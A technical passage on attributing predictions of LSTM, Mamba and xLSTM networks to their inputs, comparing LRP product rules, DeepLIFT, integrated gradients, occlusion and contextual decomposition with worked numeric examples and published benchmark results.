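Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, writes out the signal-take-all rule for a full LSTM step by treating each gate as part of an activation function. A unit then computes g·tanh(z), where g is the gate's value, and its relevance passes unchanged to z. The only operations left are sums, and the epsilon rule divides relevance among their terms.

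For example, a cell with one unit might have an old memory of 1, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a new signal of 0.8. The new memory is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. If a relevance of 1 reaches it, 0.69 goes to the old memory and 0.31 to the new signal. The signal's pre-activation of 1.1 is the sum of 0.8 from the current word, 0.2 from the previous step's output and 0.1 from the bias. Of the signal's 0.31, the word therefore gets 0.22, the previous output 0.06 and the bias 0.03. The previous output's share is then added to the old memory's 0.69, and the process repeats one step earlier.

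The gates received no credit, but their values still affected the result. With an input gate of 0.1, the new signal would have contributed only 0.08 of a memory of 0.98, so its share would have been 8% instead of 31%.

### The Taylor argument for signal-take-all

The 2019 chapter derives signal-take-all from deep Taylor decomposition. It assumes, as that method does for any deeper unit, that the relevance of the product is its value times a constant c:

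```
R(z_g, z_s) = σ(z_g) · tanh(z_s) · c
```

Here z_g and z_s are the pre-activations of the gate and the signal. At a root, one of the two factors has to be zero. The sigmoid never is, so the tanh must be, which means z_s = 0. The nearest root therefore leaves the gate as it is and switches the signal off. The first-order terms at that point are:

```
gate      σ′(z_g) · tanh(0) · c · (z_g − z_g)  =  0
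signal    σ(z_g) · tanh′(0) · c · (z_s − 0)    =  σ(z_g) · z_s · c
```

The gate's term is zero both because z_g doesn't change and because tanh(0) is zero. The second reason applies at every root, so no choice of root would give the gate a share. The argument is therefore firmer than the one for the z-plus rule, where different permitted roots gave very different answers.

But the Taylor argument depends on using pre-activations as the variables. If we expand the product g·s in terms of the outputs g and s, then g = 0 is also a root. Expanding around a closed gate and an unchanged signal assigns the whole product to the gate, with no remainder. For a gate of 0.1 and a signal of 0.9, this root is nearer than the one at s = 0. A sigmoid can't output exactly zero, but at a pre-activation of −10 it outputs about 0.00005. A "gate-take-all" rule would therefore have a similar justification, so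 the Taylor argument alone doesn't determine which factor should get the credit.

When the tanh saturates, the first-order term overstates the product of gate and signal. With a gate pre-activation of 0, a signal pre-activation of 3 and c = 1, the product is 0.5 × 0.995 = 0.498, but the first-order term is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, about three times too large. Both numbers include the gate's factor of 0.5, which cancels in their ratio, so the relative error is the same as for a tanh unit without a gate. Samek and colleagues likewise conclude that the error is negligible while the tanh is nearly linear, even if the gate is saturated.

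If we replace the tanh with the identity, the product becomes σ(z_g)·z_s. With the gate held fixed, this is a straight line through zero, so the first-order term equals the product (both are 1.5 in the example). The same is true if we replace the tanh with a ReLU and z_s is positive. When z_s is negative, the ReLU makes the product zero, so there is nothing to distribute.

For tanh, signal-take-all passes on the product's actual relevance instead of the inflated first-order term. This rescaling is less harmful here than in a weighted sum because only z_s changes between the root and the actual point. The remainder therefore also belongs to the signal, and no other recipient's share could be wrong. A more important assumption is that the gate keeps its value while the signal is switched off. The network computes the gate from the same inputs as the signal, so an input can affect the output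 through the gate alone.

### When the gate carries the decision

Signal-take-all can miss an input's effect through the gate. For example, let y = σ(10·x_1 − 5)·tanh(x_2), with both inputs equal to 1. The gate is 0.993 and y is 0.757. Setting x_1 to zero closes the gate and reduces y to 0.005, yet signal-take-all gives x_1 a score of zero and x_2 the full 0.757.

Arras and colleagues found this pattern in a trained network. In their simple game, an agent moves left or right along a line and has to pick up a moneybag before any coins count. They trained an LSTM to predict the final reward from the sequence of moves. It learned to store whether the agent had the moneybag and to use this to open the input gate of a coin counter. Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The proportional and half-half rules gave relevance to the moneybag and the moves that led to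 it, although a little relevance stayed in the gates, mainly at the first step.

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) sets the networks' weights by hand, so how they work is known. One network checks whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an *a* somewhere before a *b*. A counter records each *b* that follows an *a*, and the *a* affects this counter only by opening its input gate. For the string *acb*, signal-take-all gave a positive score to the *b* but not to the *a*, even though removing the *a* would change the answer.

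The 2017 paper anticipates part of this objection, arguing that the gate's value already counts because it determines how much relevance the product receives from the layer above. The one-step example confirms this, because a smaller input gate left less relevance for the new signal. But this only accounts for how strongly the gate scaled the signal, not for which inputs set the gate. In the moneybag game, the coins get the right amount of credit for an open gate, but the event that opened the gate gets no credit.

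Gates also differ from connection weights. Training fixes a weight, so no input can be responsible for it, but an LSTM recomputes its gates from its inputs at every step. A trained network may also use its gates for more than filtering. On simple arithmetic tasks, Arras and colleagues found that signal-take-all, which assigns no relevance to the gates, worked less well when the LSTM had more memory cells. They suspect that the gates had begun to store the numbers.

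A better practical argument for keeping relevance out of the gates is that it would have to pass through a sigmoid, where the epsilon rule reverses its sign when the pre-activation is negative and inflates it when the pre-activation is near zero. Signal-take-all avoids this by passing relevance only through tanh units. Ancona and colleagues note that epsilon-LRP can work on an LSTM if one adjusts the rule for products and avoids the problematic activation functions.

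The user therefore has to either ignore whatever acts through the gates or include it with scores that may have the wrong sign or size. Ignoring it loses little if the gates mostly filter, but the user usually doesn't know in advance how a trained network uses its gates.

### How relevance fades through the memory cell

Relevance has to pass through one forget gate for every step it travels back along the memory. Write p_t for the product of input gate and signal at step t, so that the memory is c_t = p_t + f_t·c_{t−1}. Let k be the relevance of c_t divided by c_t. The epsilon rule with ε = 0 gives k·p_t to the new product and k·f_t·c_{t−1} to the term with the old memory, and signal-take-all passes the latter on to the memory in full. Repeating this gives:

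```
relevance of p_t        k · p_t
relevance of p_{t−1}    k · f_t · p_{t−1}
relevance of p_{t−2}    k · f_t · f_{t−1} · p_{t−2}
```

Each further step back in time adds another forget gate to the product. If every gate is 0.9, a signal from 20 steps ago is multiplied by 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12. Arras and colleagues derive this product for a simplified cell in which each signal depends only on the current input, so no relevance passes through earlier outputs.

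In such a cell, the fading accurately reflects the cell's computation. Writing out the memory equation for 20 steps gives the same products of gates, so a signal from 20 steps ago contributes only 12% of its original value to the current memory. Removing that signal, with the gates unchanged, would lower the memory by that amount.

The plain gradient contains the same products, so along the memory the forget gate shrinks the scores of gradient × input and LRP by the same factor. Samek and colleagues saw the two methods differ in an LSTM that reads questions about images. Gradient × input seemed to favour the last words of a question, while LRP could give a high score to "color" near the beginning. They suggest that the forget gate probably makes the gradient vanish, but its effect along the memory is common to both methods, so the difference must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the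 paths through gates and earlier outputs. They base the observation on a handful of example questions.

Fading is an artefact when the network carries information forward by another route. Hao built a second network for the letter-pair task that imitates a machine moving between a few fixed states as it reads. Its forget gate clears the memory at every step, but the current state survives because the previous output sets the next input gate. Signal-take-all sends no relevance along that path, so only the last letter ever gets a score. For *acbb*, the map for the counter network highlights both *b*s and the map for this network highlights only the final *b*, although the two networks classify every string identically. Gradient × input also scored only the last letter here, so the failure is not specific to LRP.

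A related problem arises when a forget gate correctly closes. If a word makes the network discard what it has stored about earlier words, those words rightly lose their relevance. But the word that closed the gate gets no relevance for doing so, even if closing it reversed the prediction.

Relevance can also disappear when all the forget gates are open. Another of Hao's networks compares the number of *a*s and *b*s by adding a fixed amount to the memory for each *a* and subtracting it for each *b*. After *ab* the memory is back at zero, so it receives none of the later relevance and neither letter gets a score. That is right for the pair as a whole, but each letter did change the count. Hao tested this on 1,000 strings that each begin with such a balanced stretch or pass through one. With gate pre-activations of 10, the balanced stretch got no scores in 92.3% of strings. With pre-activations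 of 4, the memory did not cancel exactly, and this happened in only 0.2%, but the less saturated gates lowered the network's accuracy from 100% to 90.1%.

### DeepLIFT at a product

DeepLIFT's scores should add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the reference. Ancona and colleagues use a small function to show that this fails at a product:

```
h = ReLU(x_1 − 1) · ReLU(x_2)
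```

Let x_1 = 3 and x_2 = 2, with zero as the reference for both. Each ReLU outputs 2, so h is 4. At the reference h is 0, so the scores should add up to 4.

For the first ReLU, the pre-activation rises from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, so DeepLIFT's factor is 2/3. For the second, both rise from 0 to 2, so the factor is 1. The formula of Ancona and colleagues changes the slopes only at activation functions, so the product keeps its ordinary derivative, which is 2 with respect to each ReLU's output. The scores are therefore 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4 for x_1 and 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 for x_2.

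| Method | x_1 | x_2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Occlusion gives the same scores as DeepLIFT because removing either input removes the whole output, but occlusion was not designed to produce scores that sum to the output. Integrated gradients produces scores that do, because it uses the true gradient of the whole function, including the product.

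In general, the total is off by the change in the gate times the change in the signal. With a sigmoid gate this error is not always a doubling, because the gate isn't zero at the reference. Suppose the gate is 0.5 and the signal is 0 at the reference. If their actual values are 0.9 and 0.8, the product rises by 0.72, but the scores add up to 1.04. If the gate instead closes to 0.1 and the signal is still 0.8, the product rises by 0.08 but the scores add up to −0.24, so even the sign of the total is wrong.

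We can correct this by multiplying each factor's change by the average of the other factor's values at the reference and the input. In the first case, the gate gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the signal gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which add up to 0.72. The failure therefore comes from using the ordinary derivative at the product, not from comparing the input with a reference.

Ancona and colleagues advise against using their version of DeepLIFT on LSTMs, where they found that it diverged from integrated gradients and gave no meaningful results. Arras and colleagues extend the criticism to the same paper's LSTM test of epsilon-LRP. They consider that test inconclusive about LRP because it also used the ordinary derivative at products, which breaks conservation.

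## Which methods can be used on sigmoid and tanh networks instead?

Several methods don't require a root point, non-negative activations or units that switch off, but each makes its own assumption. The table compares them on the gated function from the previous section, y = σ(10·x_1 − 5)·tanh(x_2), in which x_1 opens the gate and x_2 supplies the signal. Both inputs are again 1, so the output is about 0.76. For methods that need a reference input, both reference values are zero.

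| Method | x_1 | x_2 | Total | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 20 to 300 of each |
| Occlusion | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1 forward per input, plus 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1 forward per subset of inputs |
| DeepLIFT with signal-take-all | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 2 forward, 1 backward |

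### Gradients

Gradient × input uses the true slope of every unit, so it is valid for any differentiable network. It replaces the ReLU conditions with the assumption that the output changes linearly between the input and zero. The gate in the example is nearly saturated, with a slope of 0.0066, so x_1 gets a score of only 0.05 even though the output depends on it. A low score can therefore mean either that an input is unimportant or that it acts through a saturated unit.

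Integrated gradients doesn't need the function to be linear. It averages gradients along a path, including the steep part of the sigmoid around x_1 = 0.5, but the scores depend on which path we choose. If we raise x_1 first and x_2 afterwards, x_1 gets a score of 0, because the signal is still zero while the gate opens. In the opposite order, x_1 gets 0.75 and x_2 gets 0.01. The straight line gives 0.45 and 0.31. The scores add up to the same total on all three paths, so we can't use the total to choose between them.

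Choosing the baseline also takes work. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, applied integrated gradients to LSTMs that classify reviews. After long experimentation and advice from the method's creators, they chose a sequence of full stops as the baseline and rescaled each review's scores by their standard deviation. About 6% of the Yelp reviews still gave unusable scores because of numerical problems. Integrated gradients is also slow. On a small Mamba language model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured 0.97 seconds per explanation with 30 steps, against 0.034 seconds for gradient × input.

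### Removing inputs

Occlusion needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any activation function. However, it assumes that the network's response to an altered input helps explain its response to the original. Arras and colleagues removed words from reviews either by deleting them or by setting their vectors to zero. The two methods gave similar results in their tests, although deletion can break a sentence's syntax. In a rainfall model, a zero may mean a dry day or, if the data have been rescaled, an average one, so the scaling determines which of these the original input is compared with.

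Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that occlusion misses redundant inputs. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, removing one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Occlusion overcounts in the gated function, where both inputs are necessary. Each gets nearly the whole output, so the total is about twice what it should be.

Shapley values correct the total by averaging an input's effect over every order in which the inputs can be added. For x_1, the two orders give 0 and 0.75, so its score is 0.38. This avoids choosing a single path, but it assumes that all orders deserve equal weight. An exact calculation runs the network on every subset of the inputs, about a million runs for a 20-word sentence. In practice, people sample some orders, and each order takes about one run per input. Most of these runs leave out many words at once, so the inputs are even stranger than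 those used in occlusion.

### DeepLIFT with signal-take-all

DeepLIFT doesn't need a root or non-negative activations. It had trouble on LSTMs because it used the ordinary derivative at products. Combining it with signal-take-all, which holds each gate at its actual value, avoids this problem. Arras and colleagues report that this combination was among the best methods on a grammar task in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018).

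The combination assumes that gates only filter the signal, so x_1 gets zero in the table. It also conserves the difference in output only if the signal is zero at the reference. Suppose a gate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and its signal from 0.2 to 0.8. Their product rises by 0.62, but with the gate held at 0.9, the signal's change accounts for only 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The missing 0.08 is the change in the gate times the reference signal. In an LSTM, the biases and the previous output still contribute to the signal when the input is blank, so the reference signal is rarely exactly zero. We could scale the signal's share up to 0.62, but this doesn't work when only the gate changes, because the signal's share is then zero.

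### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch and colleagues designed contextual decomposition for LSTMs. The user picks a phrase, which can be a single word. The method then runs the network forward and splits its memory and its output at every step into a part β that comes from the phrase alone and a part γ that involves anything else:

```
c_t = βc_t + γc_t      cell state
y_t = β_t + γ_t        cell output
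```

All four parts start at zero. Each step then works as follows:

1. The pre-activation of each gate and of the cell input is a sum of up to four terms: one from the current word, one from β_{t−1}, one from γ_{t−1} and the bias.
2. The method divides the sigmoid's or tanh's output among these terms, so each gate and each signal becomes a sum too.
3. It multiplies out the products of gates and signals, and of forget gates and the old memory. A product goes to β if it involves only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias. Everything else goes to γ, including a bias times a bias.
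4. It divides tanh(c_t) between βc_t and γc_t and multiplies both shares by the output gate, which it leaves whole. Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting this gate as well did not improve the results.

After the last word, the output layer's weights turn β into the phrase's score for each class.

Step 2 replaces the first-order expansion. For a pre-activation made of two terms, a and b, the share of a in tanh(a + b) is its average effect over the two possible orders:

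```
L(a) = ½·[tanh(a) − tanh(0)] + ½·[tanh(a + b) − tanh(b)]
```

Suppose the phrase contributes 2 and the other words contribute 1, so z = 3 and the output is 0.995. Adding the phrase first raises the tanh from 0 to 0.964. Adding it second raises the tanh from 0.762 to 0.995, a gain of 0.233. The phrase's share is the average of the two gains, 0.599. The same calculation gives the other words (0.762 + 0.031)/2 = 0.396, and the shares add up to 0.995. These are the Shapley values of a single unit, which take little computation because there are few terms. Gradient × input gave the same two contributions only 0.020 and 0.010.

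The shares also stay moderate when terms nearly cancel. If the contributions are 5 and −4.9, the tanh unit outputs 0.0997. Dividing by z would give scores of 4.98 and −4.88, while this method gives 1.05 and −0.95.

A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so we must also decide how to assign that 0.5. Murdoch and colleagues got better results by always putting the bias first in the order. The bias is then assigned σ(b), which includes the 0.5, and the other terms share the difference between σ(b) and the gate's output. For a gate with a bias of 1 and contributions of 2 from the phrase and −1 from the other words, the shares are 0.731, 0.301 and −0.151, which add up to the gate's output of 0.881.

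If this gate multiplies the signal above, the phrase contributes (0.731 + 0.301) × 0.599 = 0.618 to the product, and the remaining 0.258 goes to γ.

Contextual decomposition therefore doesn't need a root, linearity or non-negative activations. It does assume that any interaction between the phrase and other words belongs to the other words. In the gated function from the start of this section, x_1 alone gets 0 and x_2 alone gets 0.005, but the two as one phrase get 0.76. Nearly all of the output comes from their interaction, which none of the methods in the table reveals. Murdoch and colleagues use this approach to study negation by subtracting the scores of "not" and of the negated phrase from the score of the two together.

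However, *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), which builds a measure of interaction on the method, notes that it divides credit between a phrase and its interactions only approximately. In the tanh example, the phrase's share is supposed to come from the phrase alone, but it would fall from 0.599 to 0.484 if the other words contributed 3 instead of 1. The method also gives no credit to an input that acts only through the output gate. It needs a separate forward pass for each phrase, so scoring every word takes one pass per word.

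### LSTMs designed for explanation

Someone who has not yet trained a model can choose one that is easier to explain. Arras and colleagues propose an LSTM whose memory never decreases:

```
s_t = a·σ(W_s x_t + b_s)             cell input, with a = 2, 3 or 4
i_t = σ(U_i y_{t−1} + b_i)           input gate
o_t = σ(U_o y_{t−1} + b_o)           output gate
c_t = c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ s_t            cell state, starting at zero
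y_t = o_t ⊙ a′·tanh(c_t)             cell output, with a′ = 1, 2 or 4
```

This modified LSTM has no forget gate, so relevance doesn't fade as it travels back through the time steps. The cell input s_t is always positive, so contributions to the memory can't cancel. The gates receive only the outputs of memory cells, and the current input enters only through s_t. The final memory is then the sum of the products i_t·s_t, where i_t is the input gate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that, if the network predicts only at the end and the gates get no relevance, each step's share of the relevance is its product divided by this sum.

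A sigmoid cell input never outputs zero, so even an uninformative step adds to the memory. With a = 2 and all pre-activations at zero, each step adds 0.5. After 100 steps the memory would be 50 and its tanh would be saturated. Arras and colleagues counter this drift with negative biases. With a bias of −3 on the cell input and the input gate, an uninformative step adds 0.0045, or 0.45 over 100 steps.

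The negative bias causes a problem if we also want scores for the separate features within a step. It often makes the sigmoid's pre-activation negative, and the epsilon rule then reverses the signs of the scores when it passes through the sigmoid. Scores for whole steps avoid this because s_t depends only on the current input, so we can stop at s_t.

The Taylor argument for signal-take-all also fails here, because neither factor of the product can be zero. The proportional rule becomes safe, however, since both factors are positive and its denominator therefore can't be zero. Arras and colleagues used a version of this LSTM without an output gate for the moneybag game.

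They also describe a version with no gates, in which the memory just adds up the cell inputs. They say it can still solve sequential problems because different cells can learn to specialise in different time steps. But under their equations, shuffling the steps leaves the final memory unchanged, so such a network could not subtract the second of two numbers from the first unless the input marked their positions.

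RUDDER, the method for delayed rewards, includes the same designs and adds one for integrated gradients, which keeps a tanh cell input and fixes the forget and output gates at 1. However, Arjona-Medina and colleagues used only the differences between successive predictions in their experiments. They avoided LRP and integrated gradients because both use information from later in the sequence, which can make the redistributed rewards vary a lot. Taking differences requires one forward pass, works with any activation function and gives scores that add up to the final prediction, apart from a constant starting value. It assumes that the network makes sensible predictions from incomplete sequences. The scores also depend on the order of events, because a step gets credit only for what it adds to the steps before it. On their three artificial tasks, an LSTM without forget or output gates was enough.

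The loss in accuracy from using these designs is largely unknown. Arras and colleagues say that the simpler LSTM can potentially solve the same problems as a standard one but may need more memory cells, and they don't compare the accuracy of the two.

A smaller change is to keep the gates and replace the tanh with a ReLU or the identity. This makes the Taylor expansion of a gated product exact, but the gates are still sigmoids, and the signal no longer has an upper limit. Arras and colleagues mention this option but do not report how it affects accuracy.

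### Mamba and xLSTM

Mamba's memory update has no tanh either:

```
h_t = A_t·h_{t−1} + B_t·x_t
y_t = C_t·h_t
```

A_t acts like a forget gate, B_t like an input gate and C_t like an output gate, and Mamba computes all three from its input. Each block then multiplies the memory's output by another gate, a SiLU applied to a weighted sum of the block's input.

To build MambaLRP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues started from gradient × input and repaired the three places where it fails to conserve relevance. At a SiLU unit, they use the identity rule, which holds σ(z) constant. In the memory, they hold A_t, B_t and C_t constant, which makes the update linear and amounts to signal-take-all. At the second gate, gradient × input counts the product twice, as it does in an LSTM, so they hold half of the product constant:

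```
output = 0.5·(u·v) + 0.5·[u·v held constant]
```

Here u is the memory's output and v is the gate. This removes the double counting and gives each factor half of the relevance. The user then runs ordinary gradient × input on the modified network, which takes one forward and one backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the repairs by blanking out inputs in order of score, once starting with the highest and once with the lowest. They then measured the gap between the two output curves, where a larger gap is better.

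| Version | Film reviews | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| No repair at SiLU units | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| No repair at the second gate | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Second gate held constant instead of half-half | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| No repair in the memory | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The repair in the memory matters by far the most, while the one at SiLU units makes little difference. Holding the second gate constant conserves relevance, yet it did worse than leaving the double counting in place, so conservation can't be the whole reason the half-half rule works. In standard LSTMs, by contrast, Arras and colleagues found that signal-take-all worked much better than half-half. One likely reason for the difference is that an LSTM's gate sends its half of the relevance through a sigmoid, where the epsilon rule is unreliable, whereas Mamba's second gate is a SiLU, which passes relevance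 on reliably.

MambaLRP still gives no credit to an input that acts only by changing what the memory keeps. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) addresses this for VMamba, an image model built on Mamba. Like DeepLIFT, it explains the difference between the outputs for an image and a reference. It uses the averaging correction from the DeepLIFT example in the previous section for products of two factors, and the factors' Shapley values for the three-factor term that writes new input into the memory. It averages the results over four random-noise references, so one explanation takes several passes.

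MambaLIFT's scores add up to the difference in output, to within rounding error. When Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT was more faithful than MambaLRP and integrated gradients. When they blurred the pixels instead, it had no clear advantage over MambaLRP. They also caution that scores with the correct total don't necessarily predict what happens when someone changes part of the network.

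Another approach rewrites the layer so that explanation tools for transformers can be applied to it. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) expresses a Mamba layer as a matrix multiplied by its input and treats the matrix like a transformer's attention weights. It does the same for RWKV and Griffin, two other recurrent language models. The matrix entry that links an early step to a later one contains the product of all the A_t in between, just as relevance in an LSTM passes through a product of forget gates. The matrix depends on the input, and treating it as fixed weights ignores that dependence. *LaTIM* (2025) breaks Mamba's computation down token by token for a similar purpose. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) finds few studies that examine explanation methods for Mamba thoroughly.

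xLSTM, a 2024 successor to the LSTM, uses exponential functions for some of its gates. An exponential is never zero, so the Taylor argument for signal-take-all carries over. Dividing such a gate's output by its pre-activation fails for the same reasons as with a sigmoid. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues expect their rules to suit other architectures with multiplicative gates, but they tested them only on Mamba models, so anyone who uses them on xLSTM should first check the scores by removing inputs.

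## What have tests on recurrent models found?

Since 2018, several research groups have compared attribution methods on LSTMs and similar networks. On standard LSTMs, signal-take-all clearly beat the other LRP rules for products. We learn less from these tests about how to treat sigmoid and tanh units, and almost nothing about guided backpropagation, because most groups didn't test it.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

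Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained LSTMs on arithmetic simple enough for the correct scores to be obvious. Each input is a sequence of random numbers, two of which arrive in a separate input channel. The LSTM must either add these two or subtract the later from the earlier, and ignore the rest. For subtraction, the earlier number's score should rise in proportion to its value (a correlation of 100%), the later number's score should fall in proportion to its value (−100%), and every other step should score zero.

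The tests used 50 trained LSTMs for each task, each with a single memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. The networks learned on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and solved sequences of 13 or 14 steps almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 0.0001. A wrong score therefore points to a fault in the attribution method rather than in the network. The table gives averages over the 50 networks, in percent.

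| Method | Addition: correlation with earlier, later number | Subtraction: correlation with earlier, later number | Subtraction: share of all scores on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 100.0, 100.0 | 98.5, −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient × input | 100.0, 100.0 | 97.9, −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 100.0, 100.0 | 99.0, −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100.0, 100.0 | −25.9, −50.0 | 49.4 |
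| LRP, half-half | 29.0, 51.5 | 7.7, −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, absolute-value | 7.0, 12.4 | 1.2, −23.0 | 15.1 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8, 10.1 | 3.1, −8.4 | 15.0 |

A method that spread its scores evenly over 13 or 14 steps would put about 15% of the total on the two numbers. On subtraction, the proportional and absolute-value rules do no better.

All four LRP variants use the epsilon rule for weighted sums and pass relevance through a tanh in the same way. They differ only in how they handle products, so comparing them gives good evidence about the product rules but not about whether the shared treatment of tanh is right in general.

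This test was easy for gradient × input. A network that computes the difference of two numbers almost exactly should have slopes close to 1 and −1, and multiplying these by the inputs gives the correct scores whatever happens inside the network. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method works on networks whose output responds nonlinearly to the inputs.

Occlusion and contextual decomposition passed on addition but failed on subtraction, which, unlike addition, requires the LSTM to remember which number came first. Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion failed because the networks had always seen two relevant numbers in training and responded oddly when one was missing. They suspect that contextual decomposition failed because of saturated gates, but they tested neither explanation. Contextual decomposition's results also varied widely between networks, with a standard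 deviation of 39 points for the earlier number.

The tasks also suit signal-take-all, because these small networks have to pass the numbers through the tanh signal. In larger networks, the gates may store the numbers instead. Arras and colleagues note in their longer account of the experiment that this can also happen if all the numbers to be added are positive. They treat the test as a minimum requirement and don't conclude that a method that passes it will work on a complex model.

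### Removing words from film reviews

For a more realistic test, Arras and colleagues used an LSTM that reads sentences from film reviews in both directions and rates them on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. It rated 46.3% of the test sentences correctly. They removed up to three words from each of the 1,849 sentences with at least ten words. They removed the highest-scoring words first from correctly rated sentences, which should make accuracy fall, and the lowest-scoring words first from wrongly rated ones, which should make it rise.

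They rescaled the results so that removing random words scores 0 and the best version of occlusion scores 100.

| Method | Highest-scoring words removed | Lowest-scoring words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (change in probability) | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion (change in class score) | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
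| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute-value | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half-half | −3 | 3 |

The standard deviations in the first column go up to 16 points, so the top four methods are effectively tied there. Occlusion also has an advantage because it removes a word and measures the change, which is almost exactly what the test does. Signal-take-all scores nearly as well as occlusion with a single backward pass.

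The methods rank differently on reviews than on subtraction. Contextual decomposition and occlusion do well on reviews, probably because one strongly worded adjective often determines the rating and word order matters less. Gradient × input drops from near-perfect on subtraction to 66 on reviews, as we would expect if it scored well on subtraction only because that task was linear.

The signal-take-all heatmaps also gave plausible scores to negated phrases. In 213 phrases like "not good" that the network rated negative, the negating word scored 2.5 on average in favour of that rating and the positive word scored −1.4. However, there is no independent record of how the network handled these phrases to check the scores against.

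### Hybrid documents and verb agreement

Deleting words can leave a broken sentence, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles normal text. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) designed two tests that leave sentences intact.

One test used hybrid documents, made by shuffling sentences from Yelp reviews or newsgroup posts and joining them ten at a time. After a network classified a hybrid document, the word that the explanation method scored highest for that class should come from a text that belonged to it. The other test used about 1.4 million Wikipedia sentences, each cut off just before the verb. The network predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural, and the highest-scoring word should be the verb's subject.

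For comparison, they used 188 newsgroup posts in which people had marked the relevant words. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked word was right on an LSTM.

| Method | Yelp hybrids | Newsgroup hybrids | Words marked by people | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT, signal-take-all | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
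| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Gradient × input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Occlusion, one word | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

LIMSSE, which Poerner and colleagues introduced, runs the network on thousands of snippets of the text and fits a linear model to the outputs. The snippets have at most six words, so LIMSSE can miss a subject far from its verb. It scores 0.67 on verb agreement, barely above the 0.66 from always choosing the last word before the verb.

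Comparing an explanation with the words that annotators marked as relevant measures its plausibility. Poerner and colleagues give the example of the surname Kolstad, which appears 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network may well use the name as a clue to the topic, but the annotators did not mark it as relevant.

Comparing architectures gives some indirect evidence about activation functions. On the newsgroup hybrids, the top words were right this often:

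| Network | LRP | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with ReLU | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GRU | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| LSTM | 0.79 | 0.59 |

The two methods agree on the ReLU network, as expected. A GRU is a recurrent network with gates but no separate memory cell, and its state always stays between −1 and 1. Poerner and colleagues suggest that gradients work fairly well on it because sigmoid and tanh are almost linear in that range. This overstates how linear tanh is, since its slope falls from 1 at z = 0 to 0.42 at z = 1. An LSTM's memory can grow well beyond 1, so the tanh applied to it can saturate much more.

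Saturation may not be the whole explanation, though. Integrated gradients should handle saturation, but with 50 steps it raised the LSTM's result only from 0.59 to 0.60. Poerner and colleagues expected a bigger improvement and think the method may need more steps.

### When the subject gets a low score

The verb test assumes that a network has used the subject if it predicts the right verb form. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. For example, a network could predict a plural verb because the sentence begins with "few".

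Hao later made the opposite assumption, that signal-take-all LRP is reliable, and used it to test whether a language model, a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer, identifies subjects. He applied LRP to the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural forms of the verb, and counted how often the subject had the largest relevance score in absolute value.

| Example | Correct verb form | Subject had the largest score |
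|---|---|---|
| The senators laugh | 100% | 65% |
| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84% | 32% |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69% | 16% |
| The farmers smile and swim | 99% | 25% |

The model tended to be more accurate on sentence types where the subject more often had the largest score (a correlation of 0.65 across all types). Hao concludes that the model matches verbs with their subjects. But in the last example, "swim" can take its form from "smile", so a low score for the subject may be correct. The word "the" often scored at least as high as the noun after it, which is harder to explain because "the" is the same in the singular and the plural.

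An experiment like this can't validate both the model and the attribution method at the same time. Poerner and colleagues relied on the network to judge the methods, and Hao did the reverse.

### The dispute over the 2018 LSTM test

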